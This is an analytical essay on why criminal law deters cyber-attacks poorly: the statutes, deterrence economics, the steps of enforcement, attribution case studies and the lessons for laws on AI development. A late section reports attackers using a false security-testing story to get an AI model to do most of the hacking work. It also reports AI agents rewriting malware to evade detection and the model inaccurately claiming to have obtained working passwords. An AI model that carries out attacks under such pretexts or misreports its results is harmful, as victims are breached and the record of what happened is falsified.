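# Why Criminal Law Deters Cyber-Attacks Poorly, and What That Implies for Laws Against Malicious AI Development

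## What deterrence requires, and the steps from a cyber-attack to a conviction

Deterrence by criminal law is the prevention of crime through the threat of punishment. It works mostly on people the police never meet, who consider an offence, expect the likely punishment to outweigh the gain, and decide against it. Cyber-attacks are hard to deter this way because an attacker can act from another continent, under a false name, against a victim who may not notice for months. Few attackers are ever tried. Laws against some kinds of AI development would rely on the same police, prosecutors and courts, so computer crime is a natural place to look for evidence of how such laws might fare.

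Punishment is only one way to prevent attacks. A well-defended network also discourages attackers, even if nobody knows who they are. To impose a criminal penalty, the state must identify the attacker, bring them to court and prove the case.

### What the law counts as a cyber-attack

US federal law has no single definition of cybercrime, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* (2023). The word can cover every crime that involves a computer, or only crimes that target one. The narrower sense is more useful here. The main American statute on such crimes is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, section 1030 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. Its offences include breaking into a computer and taking information, damaging a computer, trafficking in passwords, and demanding money under threat of damage, as well as attempting or conspiring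 to do these things.

The British equivalent is the UK Parliament's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*. Its main offences, as later amendments have left them, are these:

| Section | Conduct | State of mind | Maximum prison term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Using a computer to gain unauthorised access to programs or data | Intends the access and knows it is unauthorised | 2 years |
| 2 | The same, as a step towards a more serious crime | Also intends to commit or assist that crime | 5 years |
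| 3 | An unauthorised act in relation to a computer | Knows it is unauthorised; intends to impair a computer or its data, or is reckless about doing so | 10 years |
| 3ZA | An unauthorised act that causes serious damage or a significant risk of it | Knows it is unauthorised; intends the damage or is reckless about it | 14 years, or life in the gravest cases |
| 3A | Making, supplying or obtaining tools for most of these offences | Intends criminal use; for a supplier, believing such use likely is enough | 2 years |

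Criminal liability for computer misuse depends largely on whether the act was authorised. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act*, the guidance that prosecutors in England and Wales follow, places reading someone else's screen outside section 1 because the person reading does not make a computer do anything. A denial-of-service attack, which floods a machine with traffic until legitimate users cannot reach it, falls under section 3 even if the disruption is temporary.

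The third column of the table lists the mental element, or *mens rea*, which is the state of mind that an offence requires in addition to the act. Intent means aiming at a result, knowledge means being aware of a fact, and recklessness means consciously taking a serious and unjustified risk. Negligence, the least demanding of the four, is a failure to take reasonable care and does not require awareness of the risk.

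Under the American statute, the maximum sentence for the same damage can range from one year to ten, depending on what the prosecutor can prove about the attacker's state of mind. A first offender who intentionally damages a computer by sending it malicious code faces up to ten years if the harm passes certain thresholds, such as $5,000 of loss in a year or damage to ten computers. Someone who breaks in intentionally but causes the damage recklessly faces up to five years. Someone who breaks in intentionally faces at most one year if the prosecutor can't prove any state of mind about the damage.

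### Crime as a calculation

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968) gave economists their standard model of the choice to offend. Becker assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what they could get by spending the same time and resources on something else. On this view, offenders differ from other people in their costs and benefits, and need not have unusual motives.

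Write *Y* for the income from the offence, including any thrill, *f* for the punishment converted into money, *p* for the probability of conviction, and *U* for the utility the person gets from a given sum. The expected utility of the offence is then

*EU = p · U(Y − f) + (1 − p) · U(Y)*

For a risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average outcome, this reduces to *Y − pf*, the gain minus the probability of punishment times its cost. If an attack carries a 1% chance of a punishment that the attacker would pay $100,000 to avoid, the expected cost is $1,000. Doubling either the chance of punishment or its cost raises the expected cost to $2,000.

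Given that equivalence, if offenders are risk neutral, a government can save money on detectives and trials by catching fewer offenders and punishing them more harshly, without changing the amount of crime. Becker considered the extreme case, with *p* close to zero and *f* very high, and saw something like it in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when English-speaking countries combined severe sentences with low odds of capture. People who propose longer sentences for hackers because hackers are hard to catch are also substituting severity for the likelihood of punishment.

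If offenders like risk, each further unit of punishment hurts them less than the one before, so raising the probability of conviction (*p*) deters them more than raising the punishment (*f*) by the same percentage. A proportionally harsher punishment therefore doesn't make up for a lower probability of conviction. Becker noticed that judges and other practitioners already believed probability mattered more, and concluded that if they were right, offenders must prefer risk, at least over the range of punishments in use.

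### Certainty against severity

Later research mostly supports the practitioners. Nagin's (2013) review, *Deterrence*, reported consistent evidence that police presence deters crime, but found that lengthening already long sentences has at most a modest effect. *Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017) similarly found evidence in the economics literature that more police and attractive lawful jobs reduce crime, but far less evidence that harsher punishments do.

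The individual studies are more mixed than the slogan suggests. Nagin's later chapter, *Deterrence*, singles out five as convincing. Under California's "three strikes" law, people one conviction away from a sentence of 25 years or more had arrest rates about 20% lower than a comparable group with one strike fewer, so severity had some effect, though at great expense. Longer federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. Two studies of young people reaching the age when they face adult courts and much higher penalties found no convincing fall in offending. The fifth, a randomised trial on unpaid court fines, found that the imminent threat of even a short spell in jail got people to pay. Nagin concludes from these studies that extra severity deters less as sentences get longer. Introducing some punishment where there was none matters a good deal, but raising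 a sentence from ten years to fifteen hardly matters at all.

Computer-crime statutes are already far along that curve, at least on paper. In British law, the maximum sentence for a cyber-attack that endangers life is life imprisonment.

One explanation for the flattening is that offenders discount the future. Mastrobuoni and Rivers (2016), in *Criminal Discount Factors and Deterrence*, measured this discounting using an Italian pardon of 2006 that freed more than 20,000 prisoners within weeks. Anyone who reoffended and went back to prison would serve the pardoned time on top of the new sentence. Two people with the same original sentence could therefore face different penalties for the same future crime, only because they had entered prison on different dates. Mastrobuoni and Rivers estimated an annual discount factor of 0.74 from how reoffending fell as the threatened sentence grew. To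 an offender, a year in prison that starts a year from now counts about three-quarters as much as one that starts today, and a year that starts in five years counts about 22% as much. Doubling a five-year sentence therefore makes it seem only 22% worse, and doubling a ten-year sentence makes it seem 5% worse.

Discounting of this kind breaks Becker's equivalence even for offenders with no taste for risk, because extra years come at the end of a sentence, while a higher probability of punishment applies to all of it. In *Crime, Punishment, and Myopia*, one of the two studies of the age of majority, Lee and McCrary inferred from the small change in offending at 18 that the young offenders in their data were extremely impatient, myopic, or both.

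The other common explanation is perception. Deterrence depends on what a potential offender believes about the punishment, and the National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) points out that criminals know little about the sanctions for specific crimes. A new maximum sentence cannot deter people who have not heard of it. Tyler's review for the research firm NSI (2024) found that people's estimates of risk often, but not always, affect whether they break rules, and that likelihood of punishment matters most, speed next and severity least. The ranking of speed is less certain than the others. Nagin notes that researchers have trouble measuring speed and that theory does not settle its effect, since a rational person might prefer to get a prison term over with.

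Nagin's evidence on certainty is almost entirely about the chance of apprehension, and mostly about visible police who stop crimes before they happen, a role Nagin calls the sentinel. When German forces arrested the whole Danish police force in 1944, robbery rose sharply but fraud much less. Washington's terror alerts after 2001 put more officers around the National Mall, and crime there fell. Nagin doubts that better investigation after the event raises the risk of apprehension much. This matters more for computer crime than for burglary, because computer crime looks a lot more like fraud than like street robbery, and almost all the police work on it is investigation after the event. Direct evidence is thin, and Soesanto (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence Revisited*, complained that theorists of cyber deterrence have neither large datasets nor comprehensive case studies and mostly borrow mechanisms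 from elsewhere. It is reasonable to start by assuming that certainty deters hackers more than severity does, but nobody has established this for them the way criminologists have for street crime.

### The enforcement chain

Becker's *p* depends on a series of steps, which together form the enforcement chain. Someone has to notice the attack and report it. Investigators have to attribute it, which means establishing which machine, which person and which organisation or state was behind it. Police have to get the suspect into custody, prosecutors have to prove the case, and a judge has to pass sentence. Each step has its own probability, conditional on the case having got through the step before, and *p* is the product of these probabilities.

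Here is the chain with invented numbers, chosen only to show how the arithmetic behaves. Start with 10,000 attacks.

| Step | Share that survives the step (illustrative) | Cases left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Victims report the attack | 20% | 2,000 |
| Investigators attribute it to a person | 10% | 200 |
| Police take the suspect into custody | 30% | 60 |
| A court convicts | 80% | 48 |

In the table, 10,000 attacks lead to 48 convictions, a rate of 0.48%. No single step has an absurdly low success rate, and prosecutors win four cases in five, yet more than 99 attacks in 100 lead to no conviction. If every conviction brings 36 months in prison, the expected punishment per attack is 0.48% of about 1,095 days, or roughly 5 days. In Becker's model, an attacker who would pay $300 to avoid a day in prison should go ahead with any attack that nets more than about $1,600 over the alternatives.

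Thirty-six months is not a lenient assumption, either. The Crown Prosecution Service lists the case of a teenager who received 21 months on appeal after the denial-of-service program he used and sold had launched 1.7 million attacks.

Now change one number at a time.

| Change | Convictions per attack | Expected days in prison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.48% | 5.3 |
| Double the sentence to 72 months | 0.48% | 10.5 |
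| Convict every defendant | 0.60% | 6.6 |
| Double custody, from 30% to 60% | 0.96% | 10.5 |
| Triple attribution, from 10% to 30% | 1.44% | 15.8 |

Raising the conviction rate from 80% to 100% hardly helps, while the weakest steps have the most room for improvement. Discounting further favors better attribution over longer sentences. At the Italian discount factor of 0.74, the extra three years in the second row make the sentence feel about 41% more severe, but tripling the attribution rate still triples the expected punishment.

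Among other simplifications, the calculations treat a given percentage gain as equally valuable at every step, which Nagin warns against. Someone who is arrested can lose friends, a job and a reputation whatever the court later decides, so raising the chance of arrest may deter more than raising the chance of conviction after arrest. The National Institute of Justice goes further and finds no evidence that a higher likelihood of conviction adds to deterrence.

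The risk of conviction also varies between attackers. An average of 0.48% across all attacks might mean 5% for a student in Leeds and zero for an intelligence officer whose government will never hand him over. Because the probabilities of each step are multiplied together, a zero chance of custody makes the overall chance zero, however successful the investigation, and a longer sentence adds no deterrence.

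The catch rate, meaning the share that ends in a conviction, can refer to offences or to offenders. Someone who carries out 100 attacks, each with an independent 0.48% chance of conviction, has about a 38% chance of at least one conviction. So the catch rate can be tiny per offence but fairly large per offender, at least for prolific criminals within reach of the police. These rates are invented to show which step lowers the chance of conviction most; the measured rates come later.

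### Standards of proof, and where the law can reach

Many cases fail at the later steps because a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Judges in England tell juries that they must be sure. A civil claim, in which a victim sues for compensation or a regulator seeks a penalty, usually succeeds if the claim is more likely true than not. Courts decline to put a number on reasonable doubt, but an investigator who is 70% confident of the attacker's identity has enough to win damages and far too little for a conviction. American law lets victims of computer crime sue if they have suffered certain kinds of harm, such as a loss of at least $5,000. But a judgment for damages is worth little if nobody can find the defendant or reach their money.

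The other distinction is between jurisdiction to make law and jurisdiction to enforce it. A state can forbid conduct far outside its borders, and both statutes do. The U.S. statute protects computers abroad if their use affects American commerce or communications. The UK statute requires a "significant link" with the home country, and for most offences the presence of either the offender or the target computer there is enough. Since 2015 it has also covered British nationals who act abroad, if the act is a crime in that country too.

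Jurisdiction to enforce, the legal power to arrest, search and seize, normally stops at the border. Suppose someone abroad disables a Manchester hospital's computers. That person has committed an offence under section 3, and an English court could try the case. But English police cannot arrest the suspect or seize the suspect's laptop abroad unless the other state agrees.

### Malicious and unsafe AI development

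A criminal law on AI could target two quite different kinds of conduct. Malicious AI development is building or altering an AI system so that someone can use it to do harm, such as training a model to write malware and renting it out to extortionists. Unsafe AI development is building a system that the law forbids, or building one without safeguards that the law requires, whatever the purpose. An unsafe developer may well be a respectable company working to a launch deadline. Legislators could make either kind of conduct an AI development offence, which is a crime that consists of building, altering or possessing an AI system, whether or not harm follows. Bills on AI development differ a lot in which of the two they would cover.

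The British offence of making or supplying hacking tools is a rough model for a law against malicious AI development. Security professionals use many of the same tools as criminals, which complicates the offence. According to the Crown Prosecution Service, possession alone is not an offence, and a supplier must believe, not merely suspect, that criminal use is likely. Prosecutors consider whether the tool was developed solely for crime, whether it is sold through legitimate channels and whether many people use it lawfully. A general-purpose AI model would easily pass most of these tests even if some of its users were criminals, but a model that its maker advertises to fraudsters would not.

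The old statutes offer very little against unsafe development. The American act is aimed at people who attack computers and does not cover a company that ships careless code. It even bars victims from using its civil route to sue over the negligent design of software, though it leaves other areas of law open. An offence of unsafe AI development would therefore need a different basis, and its drafters would have to decide whether carelessness should be a crime at all.

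The comparison with cybercrime is still informative, because enforcement follows the same steps whatever the offence. A small developer who alters a model at home and posts it under a pseudonym poses much the same problems for an investigator as a hacker does. So does a secret project in a country that refuses to cooperate.

A cyber-attack has a victim who may eventually notice and complain, but building a forbidden model injures nobody at the time. No one outside the project has a reason to call the police, so detection could be worse than it is for hacking. Attribution and custody, however, are close to certain for a large company that trains AI models, because it has an address, a payroll and named directors. The authorities would still have to find out what the company did and prove the mental element. To use invented numbers again, if the chance of detection is 50%, attribution and custody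 are certain, and the chance of conviction is 30%, then the catch rate per offence is 15%, about thirty times the hacker's.

The advantage police gain from repeat offending also carries over poorly to malicious AI development. Police can miss a prolific hacker's first fifty attacks and catch the fifty-first, but a single dangerous model, once copied, may be impossible to recall. Most of the evidence on deterrence also comes from street offenders, many of them poor and impatient, who are unlike the directors of an AI company. In the Italian data, Mastrobuoni and Rivers estimate a discount factor of 0.99 for highly educated offenders, which would make them respond to a doubled sentence almost as Becker's simplest model predicts. Only 3% of the released prisoners had finished secondary school, so that estimate probably rests on few people, but it is a reason not to assume that a long sentence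 would deter the directors as little as it might deter a burglar.

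## Attributing an attack to a machine, a person and a state

Attribution was the weakest step in the illustrative enforcement chain. It is difficult partly because "who did it?" can mean different things. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Lin (2016) separates three questions: which machine an attack came from, which person operated it, and which party is ultimately responsible.

Lin describes a hypothetical case in which an intruder takes control of a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84. George, a Chinese citizen and member of a Russian crime group, has hijacked her computer from a keyboard in Greece. The head of the group is a close friend of an officer in the FSB, Russia's security service. Two weeks earlier, the officer complained to his friend over dinner about some activity at the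 San Francisco site, but neither mentioned hacking.

Tracing the attack to the Greek computer would not prove that George was using it, because someone could have stolen his login. Lin compares this to a road death in which the police know whose car hit the pedestrian but not who was driving. Even if George admitted everything he did at the keyboard, it could still be unclear whom he was working for. Lin thinks one could plausibly blame Greece, China, the crime group or Russia. Forensic evidence can't settle which of them is responsible, because countries have not agreed on what makes a state responsible for hackers. A state might be unable to stop them, or it might tolerate, encourage, direct or employ them. Russia encouraged the attack if the officer's complaint was a hint, but perhaps not if it was small talk. States can exploit this ambiguity by handing the work to outsiders, a practice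 that *Honing Cyber Attribution* describes as a particular obstacle to bringing the sponsors to justice.

How far an investigation needs to go depends on its purpose. A network administrator facing a flood of traffic needs the addresses of the attacking machines at once, to block them, but doesn't need anyone's name. A government considering sanctions needs to know which state was behind the attack, but may not need to identify the person who carried it out. A prosecutor does need to identify that person.

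### Relays in other countries

Karen's computer is a relay. Clark and Landau, in *Untangling Attribution*, call an attack through relays a multi-stage attack and consider it among the hardest to deter. The attacker at computer A breaks into B, uses B to break into C, and attacks D from C. D's records show only C's address, so an investigator has to examine C to find B, and then B to find A.

If B and C are in different countries, the investigator needs help from two foreign authorities and can't make the second request until the first produces results. By then, the second authority's records may be gone. Clark and Landau mention anecdotal evidence that attackers deliberately route their traffic through places where the police are unlikely to investigate. The odds of tracing an attack fall quickly as the path gets longer. If investigators had a 60% chance of getting usable records from each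 relay (an invented figure), they would trace a three-relay path 22% of the time and a five-relay path 8%.

One proposed remedy is to rebuild the internet so that every packet of data identifies its sender, much as a licence plate identifies a car's owner. Clark and Landau argue that this would not help against multi-stage attacks, because an intruder who has taken over someone else's computer sends traffic that identifies that computer's innocent owner. The change would also take anonymity away from dissidents, people with embarrassing medical questions, and the intelligence agencies themselves.

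### What each kind of evidence proves

Investigators usually start with network records. Every packet carries an IP address, a number that marks the point where a machine connects to the internet. The sender can forge it, but an attacker who wants anything back, such as stolen files, has to use an address that works. Investigators can look up which internet provider holds the address and compel the provider to name the subscriber. An FBI agent told Clark and Landau that investigators are looking for a person, not a computer, and these records prove at best that the traffic passed through a certain connection at a certain time. A household shares one address, some providers put many customers behind a single one, and many keep their logs only briefly. Tor, a free service that passes encrypted traffic through a series of computers around the world, hides the original address.

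Servers can reveal more if the attacker paid for them. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, distinguish between machines that an attacker hijacks, rents or owns. A company that rents out a server may hold the attacker's registration details and access logs. Attackers also reuse servers to save effort, so the same machine can connect two attacks that otherwise look unrelated. Registration details may be false, but even false ones can help if the same misspelling recurs. When the security firm Mandiant investigated a Chinese espionage group in 2013, it used such registrations to build profiles of several members. According to Lin, Mandiant was confident about the online personas but far less certain of the real names.

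Similar code is evidence that two programs have a common author, or that one author had access to the other's work. This evidence is stronger when the code is rare. Researchers were reasonably sure that the same people wrote Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, and a spying program called Duqu, because the two shared important modules that were not in general circulation. But plenty of hacking code is free to download, so a match on that code is very weak evidence. Rid and Buchanan also cite the security firm FireEye's finding that some suppliers equip several hacking groups with the same software. Investigators might then identify the supplier correctly from the code and still suspect the wrong customer.

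Investigators often identify attackers through the attackers' own mistakes. The operator of Silk Road, an online drug market, advertised it under a username he had used years earlier to ask for technical help. That older post included an email address containing his real name. Hector Monsegur, a leader of the hacking collective Anonymous, once forgot to switch on Tor before entering a chat system the FBI had already penetrated. Police arrested both men.

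Attackers' habits are weaker evidence than slips of this kind. The hacking infrastructure used by five Chinese army officers, whom the United States indicted in 2014, was idle overnight, at weekends and over lunch, Shanghai time. This pattern suggests that the hackers were office workers in Shanghai, but Rid and Buchanan warn that working hours and the language settings sometimes left in malware are easy to fake.

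Payment trails can lead investigators to people who carefully hid their activity online. Spammers need a way to take customers' money, so investigators can look for the merchant, and Clark and Landau report that jurors may find a money trail more convincing than technical evidence of someone's identity online. But the people who handle the money may know little about the attack. In one case, thieves who had broken into a card-processing company made counterfeit cards and hired people for the day to withdraw $9 million from cash machines. Bitcoin leaves a public record of every transfer, but it lists account numbers rather than names, so investigators still have to link a number to a person, typically through an exchange that knows its customers. Espionage may leave no payments to follow, since stolen aircraft plans can go straight to another country's defence ministry without being sold.

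Informants and intelligence agencies are the most useful sources on who ordered an attack. Lin thinks a spy's report from a foreign leader's office could be conclusive when combined with technical evidence. In the late 1990s, intruders stole files from the Pentagon and other American institutions in a campaign that investigators called Moonlight Maze. The military's analysts added intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead images of suspect buildings, which they checked to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment. They attributed the campaign to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

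Informants can lie, and analysts can interpret evidence to fit their expectations. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who trace an attack to local Shia activists and assume too readily that Iran gave the orders. Outsiders often can't check the conclusion because agencies protect their sources. In 2012 the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, described a destructive attack on the Saudi oil company Aramco and, a few paragraphs later, mentioned Iran's efforts in cyberspace. The press understood that Panetta was blaming Iran, but the speech contained no evidence that Iran was responsible.

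### From the Sony attack to Park Jin Hyok

A 2018 American case brought most of these kinds of evidence together. In *United States of America v. Park Jin Hyok*, a sworn statement supporting an arrest warrant, FBI agent Shields (2018) accused a North Korean programmer of taking part in three attacks. In November 2014 hackers stole films from Sony Pictures and disabled thousands of its computers. In February 2016 they took $81 million from the central bank of Bangladesh. In May 2017 the WannaCry program locked computers around the world and demanded a ransom. Investigators obtained about 100 search warrants for roughly 1,000 email and social media accounts and sent about 85 formal requests for evidence to foreign countries.

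The investigators first had to show that the attacks were connected. The malware shared unusual code and encryption keys, and the attackers had used overlapping accounts, devices and addresses. This evidence linked the attacks to one group but did not identify any of its members.

Someone had logged into one of the group's email accounts, tty198410, from the same device as accounts the hackers used against Sony and the Bangladeshi bank. For months its user hid their IP address by connecting only through a proxy service, but had set the account's calendar to Pyongyang time. The name on tty198410 and several related accounts was Kim Hyon Woo, which the FBI concluded was probably an alias.

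The link from the alias to a named person began with a password-protected file in the online storage of tty198410. Only one other account, ttykim1018, had access to the file, and that account was one of only two in tty198410's contact list. In a 2011 exchange, a user of ttykim1018 gave his name as Jin Hyok and said he was living in Dalian, a port city in north-east China. A related account was in the name of Jin Hyok Park. Both belonged to a set of accounts at Chosun Expo, a company whose programmers in Dalian did ordinary work for foreign clients. In January 2011, a manager there had emailed a client to introduce a new developer and attached his résumé, which included a date of birth, a university and a photograph.

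Shields linked Park to the North Korean state partly through a witness who had dealt with Chosun Expo and information from a foreign investigative agency. According to the agency, the company earned foreign currency for Lab 110, a hacking organisation within the North Korean government. Several of the accounts had also connected from North Korean IP addresses. Shields inferred that the regime had probably approved the users' activities, because it gives few people open access to the internet and monitors those who have it.

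The links between the accounts are hard to explain as coincidence, but they are less conclusive about who was using them. More than one person seems to have used both the hacking accounts and the Chosun Expo ones, and Shields acknowledges that even the accounts in Park's own name may have had other users. The résumé shows that a programmer called Park existed and worked for the company, but not that he wrote the program that wiped Sony's computers. Prosecutors charged him with conspiracy, which does not require proof that he personally carried out each intrusion.

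The statement also aimed only to show probable cause, the standard for an arrest warrant, which is far below what a trial requires. A later indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Jon Chang Hyok*, named Park and two other defendants. Park was probably in North Korea when the first charges became public, according to PBS NewsHour's *North Korean programmer charged in Sony hack, WannaCry attack* (2018), and so out of reach of any court that could test the evidence.

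### A forged fingerprint at the Olympics

One of the minor clues against Park was Visual C++ 6.0, a Microsoft programming tool from 1998. Most of the 32-bit malware that investigators attributed to North Korea was built with this tool, and Park's résumé listed Visual C among his skills. Shields treated this as weak evidence on its own because other programmers still liked the tool. In February 2018, somebody forged this kind of clue.

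The malware, later called Olympic Destroyer, hit computers at the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. The code of its file-wiping component modestly resembled the work of Lazarus, security researchers' name for the hackers in the Sony case. The security firm Kaspersky then found what looked like much stronger evidence, which its *The devil's in the Rich header* explains. Microsoft's standard programming tools add a hidden record, the Rich header, to the programs they build. It lists the tools used and counts the items that each one produced. Olympic Destroyer's header was identical to the header in a known Lazarus program. If the header was genuine, both programs had come from the same programming environment.

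Kaspersky then found that the header did not match the program it was supposed to describe. According to the header, the programmers had used Visual Studio 6, released in 1998. But the program referred to a Microsoft component that did not exist at that time, and it contained start-up code that only the 2010 version of Visual Studio produces. The attackers had copied the header from Lazarus. Kaspersky also found another version of the wiper with a genuine header and a timestamp less than two hours after the attack on hotels in Pyeongchang. It concluded that the attackers had forgotten to add the fake header to this version, probably because they were in a hurry.

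Axios' *Olympic Destroyer malware a false flag operation* (2018) describes another mismatch. The North Korean malware had always protected itself with passwords of more than 30 characters, while the password in Olympic Destroyer was "123". The article adds that if the United States had mistakenly blamed North Korea, the result could have been sanctions or even war.

Discovering the forgery removed a reason to suspect North Korea but did not reveal the forger. SecurityWeek reported other clues, some suggesting a hacking group with links to the Russian government and others suggesting China. Within a week of the attack, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) had raised the possibility that someone had mixed code from unrelated sources to confuse investigators. The British government publicly attributed the attack to Russia in October 2020,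 more than two and a half years after the attack, according to CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, a case summary from a NATO-accredited research centre.

### How much a match is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much damage imitators do. Suppose investigators think there is a 50% chance that a certain group carried out an attack. They then find the group's tools on the victim's network. Those tools appear in 80% of the group's own attacks and in 20% of attacks by others. The probability that the group is responsible becomes

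*P = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.40 / 0.50 = 80%*

Now suppose that half of the other attackers copy the group's tools on purpose, while the rest still have them 20% of the time by chance. The tools then appear in 60% of attacks by others, and the same match gives

*P = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.40 / 0.70 = 57%*

The group has not changed its behaviour at all, but a match that used to be good evidence now barely moves the estimate.

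More clues help, because each independent clue multiplies the odds that the group is guilty. Without imitators, a match is four times as likely if the group is guilty, and four such clues raise the investigators' confidence from 50% to over 99%. With imitators, a match is only a third more likely if the group is guilty, so passing 99% takes sixteen clues. These figures assume the clues are independent, but an attacker who forges the header may well forge the language settings too, so a dozen clues from one piece of malware may be worth little more than one.

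The initial probability matters just as much. If the group were one of ten equally likely suspects, that probability would be 10%, and the first match, assuming no imitators, would raise it to only 31%. An investigator who starts out favouring one suspect can therefore end up overconfident without misreading any of the evidence.

The most valuable clues are therefore those that an impostor would struggle to fake. Anyone with a Lazarus sample could copy its header. To fake the link between Park's accounts, an impostor would have needed to control one of the group's private accounts and plant the connection in 2013, before the attack on Sony.

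### Attribution as a matter of degree

Rid and Buchanan argue that attribution is a process of reducing uncertainty, and they dispute the idea that the internet's design makes it nearly impossible. How well it is done depends on the skill, time and range of sources that a government puts into it, so "attribution is what states make of it". In one of their examples, a researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike started from the handle "cpyy" in a series of intrusions, found a name in registration data, and then found an online photo album. Pictures in a folder called "office" led him to a building in Shanghai, the headquarters of a Chinese military unit.

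Lin broadly agrees, and adds that attackers can never be completely sure of staying hidden. Even imperfect attribution may therefore deter some of them.

This account is convincing for major attacks, and the Park case supports it, but it is less reassuring about ordinary crime. Rid and Buchanan acknowledge that investigative effort tends to depend on the damage, and that a company with no obvious losses may not look for the culprit at all. Investigators will not send 85 requests abroad over a dental practice's $20,000 loss. Rid and Buchanan's examples are also mostly successes, so they show that attribution is possible but not how often it happens.

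Rid and Buchanan's aim also differs from a prosecutor's. They ultimately want to identify an organisation or a government, and individuals matter mainly as a means of doing so. CrowdStrike's photographs were excellent evidence for that purpose. A criminal court must be sure which individual was responsible, while a government can impose sanctions on weaker evidence if it accepts the political risk.

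### When AI agents carry out the attack

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that used its AI model, Claude, for hacking. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets, including technology companies and government agencies, and a handful of successful break-ins. The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Claude then did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself, such as finding weaknesses, writing attack code, and sorting stolen data by value. Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, sometimes spending only a few minutes on several hours of Claude's work.

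Much of the usual evidence is weaker in an attack like this. The operators relied overwhelmingly on freely available security tools, so there was little distinctive code to compare. An AI agent doesn't need to keep office hours in Shanghai, so the timing of its activity reveals less about where its operators are. It can also write a fluent phishing email in the victim's language, whatever language its operators speak.

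The skill behind an attack also used to help identify the attacker. Rid and Buchanan argued in 2014 that no private group, and few governments, could build and test something like Stuxnet. That reasoning may still hold for an attack that must be tested on uranium centrifuges, but it is failing for ordinary intrusions. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The median account used AI for 16 distinct attack techniques, a range that five years earlier might have indicated a well-funded, mature operation. The spying campaign used 30, about as many as dozens of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated medium risk.

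By September 2026 Anthropic had concluded that an operation's sophistication was no longer a reliable sign of who was behind it. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers suspected state spies, extortionists and a political activist with stolen access, all running campaigns that until recently would have required a skilled team. One group, whose methods and targets were consistent with Russian state espionage, had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malware and, if so, rewrite it until they no longer did. Each rewrite may also remove some of the code that an investigator would compare with earlier attacks.

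An attacker's use of AI also gives investigators a new source of evidence, the AI provider's logs. In an ordinary intrusion, investigators have to reconstruct the attacker's plans from traces on the victim's machines. If the attacker used a commercial AI model, the provider may have the attacker's instructions, with times, targets and any cover story the attacker gave the model. In the 2025 case, Anthropic mapped the campaign, banned accounts and notified victims over about ten days. Such logs could also be good evidence of intent, since a defendant who typed "copy the customer database and draft a ransom note" could not plausibly claim to have been testing a firewall.

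An AI provider's logs identify an account, which helps an investigator about as much as an IP address does, and the account may be stolen. In one of the 2026 cases, extortionists took a victim's AI access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The provider's records would have led investigators to the victim first, much as the San Francisco records lead to Karen. A log entry in which the AI reports a successful break-in also does not prove that one took place. Claude sometimes told the 2025 attackers that it had obtained passwords that turned out not to work. An attacker who runs an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on private hardware leaves no logs with a provider.

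Logs also don't show who sponsored an attack. Anthropic blamed the 2025 campaign on a Chinese state-sponsored group, with "high confidence" according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), but Anthropic's published report contains no evidence for that conclusion. The company may have had good reasons to keep the evidence private, but outsiders are still in much the same position as Panetta's audience in 2012. Ultimate responsibility is easier to establish if a known company was running the agents, as with the OpenAI agents that entered Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

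Attackers who use AI still make careless mistakes. A French-speaking criminal in the 2026 cases, who used the name "frkoo" among others, built an automated system that searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and access keys that their developers had left inside. He or she exposed the address of one of the system's servers and left several access credentials where investigators could find them. One of the operators in the Russian case used the handle "JackPoterz", and CrowdStrike's researcher started from the same kind of clue.

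Language models could also make it much less work to find an attacker's name. The FBI had to find a few revealing connections among 1,000 accounts in several languages, and a model can read all of that in an afternoon. It could compare an anonymous author's phrasing, interests and stray biographical details with what people have written under their own names. The same arithmetic would apply to such a match as to any other clue, and an attacker can avoid being matched by asking a model to rewrite every message in a neutral style or in somebody else's. A match also requires a sample of the attacker's writing under their own name. Lin makes the same point about keystroke rhythms, which can show that the same person carried out two intrusions but can't identify that person unless a named sample is already on file.

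## Reaching suspects and evidence in another country

Once investigators have identified a suspect, they need to arrest that person and collect evidence that a court will accept. The suspect and the evidence are often in another country, where the investigators have no power to arrest or search. A dozen countries may have the right to try a hacker whom none of them can arrest. Perloff-Giles's *Transnational Cyber Offenses* describes how a federal court in Connecticut held in 2001 that it could try Alexey Ivanov, a Russian, for attacks he launched from Russia, because the harm occurred in the United States.

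Ivanov was in Connecticut only because the FBI had tricked him into coming to the United States. It set up a fake security company called Invita, invited him and his partner Vasiliy Gorshkov to Seattle for job interviews, and arrested them. Agents recorded the passwords the two men typed during the visit and used them to copy files from computers in Russia. Searching those computers without Russia's permission may have been much the same offence as the suspects' own, and the FSB later opened a criminal case against one of the agents for hacking.

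### A request for evidence, step by step

The orthodox way to get such files is mutual legal assistance, the formal procedure by which one state obtains evidence held in another. Suppose the person who disabled the Manchester hospital's computers used an email account with an American company. A request would go roughly like this:

1. British police contact their American counterparts, who tell the company to preserve a copy of the account. The company must keep it for 90 days, and the authorities can extend that.
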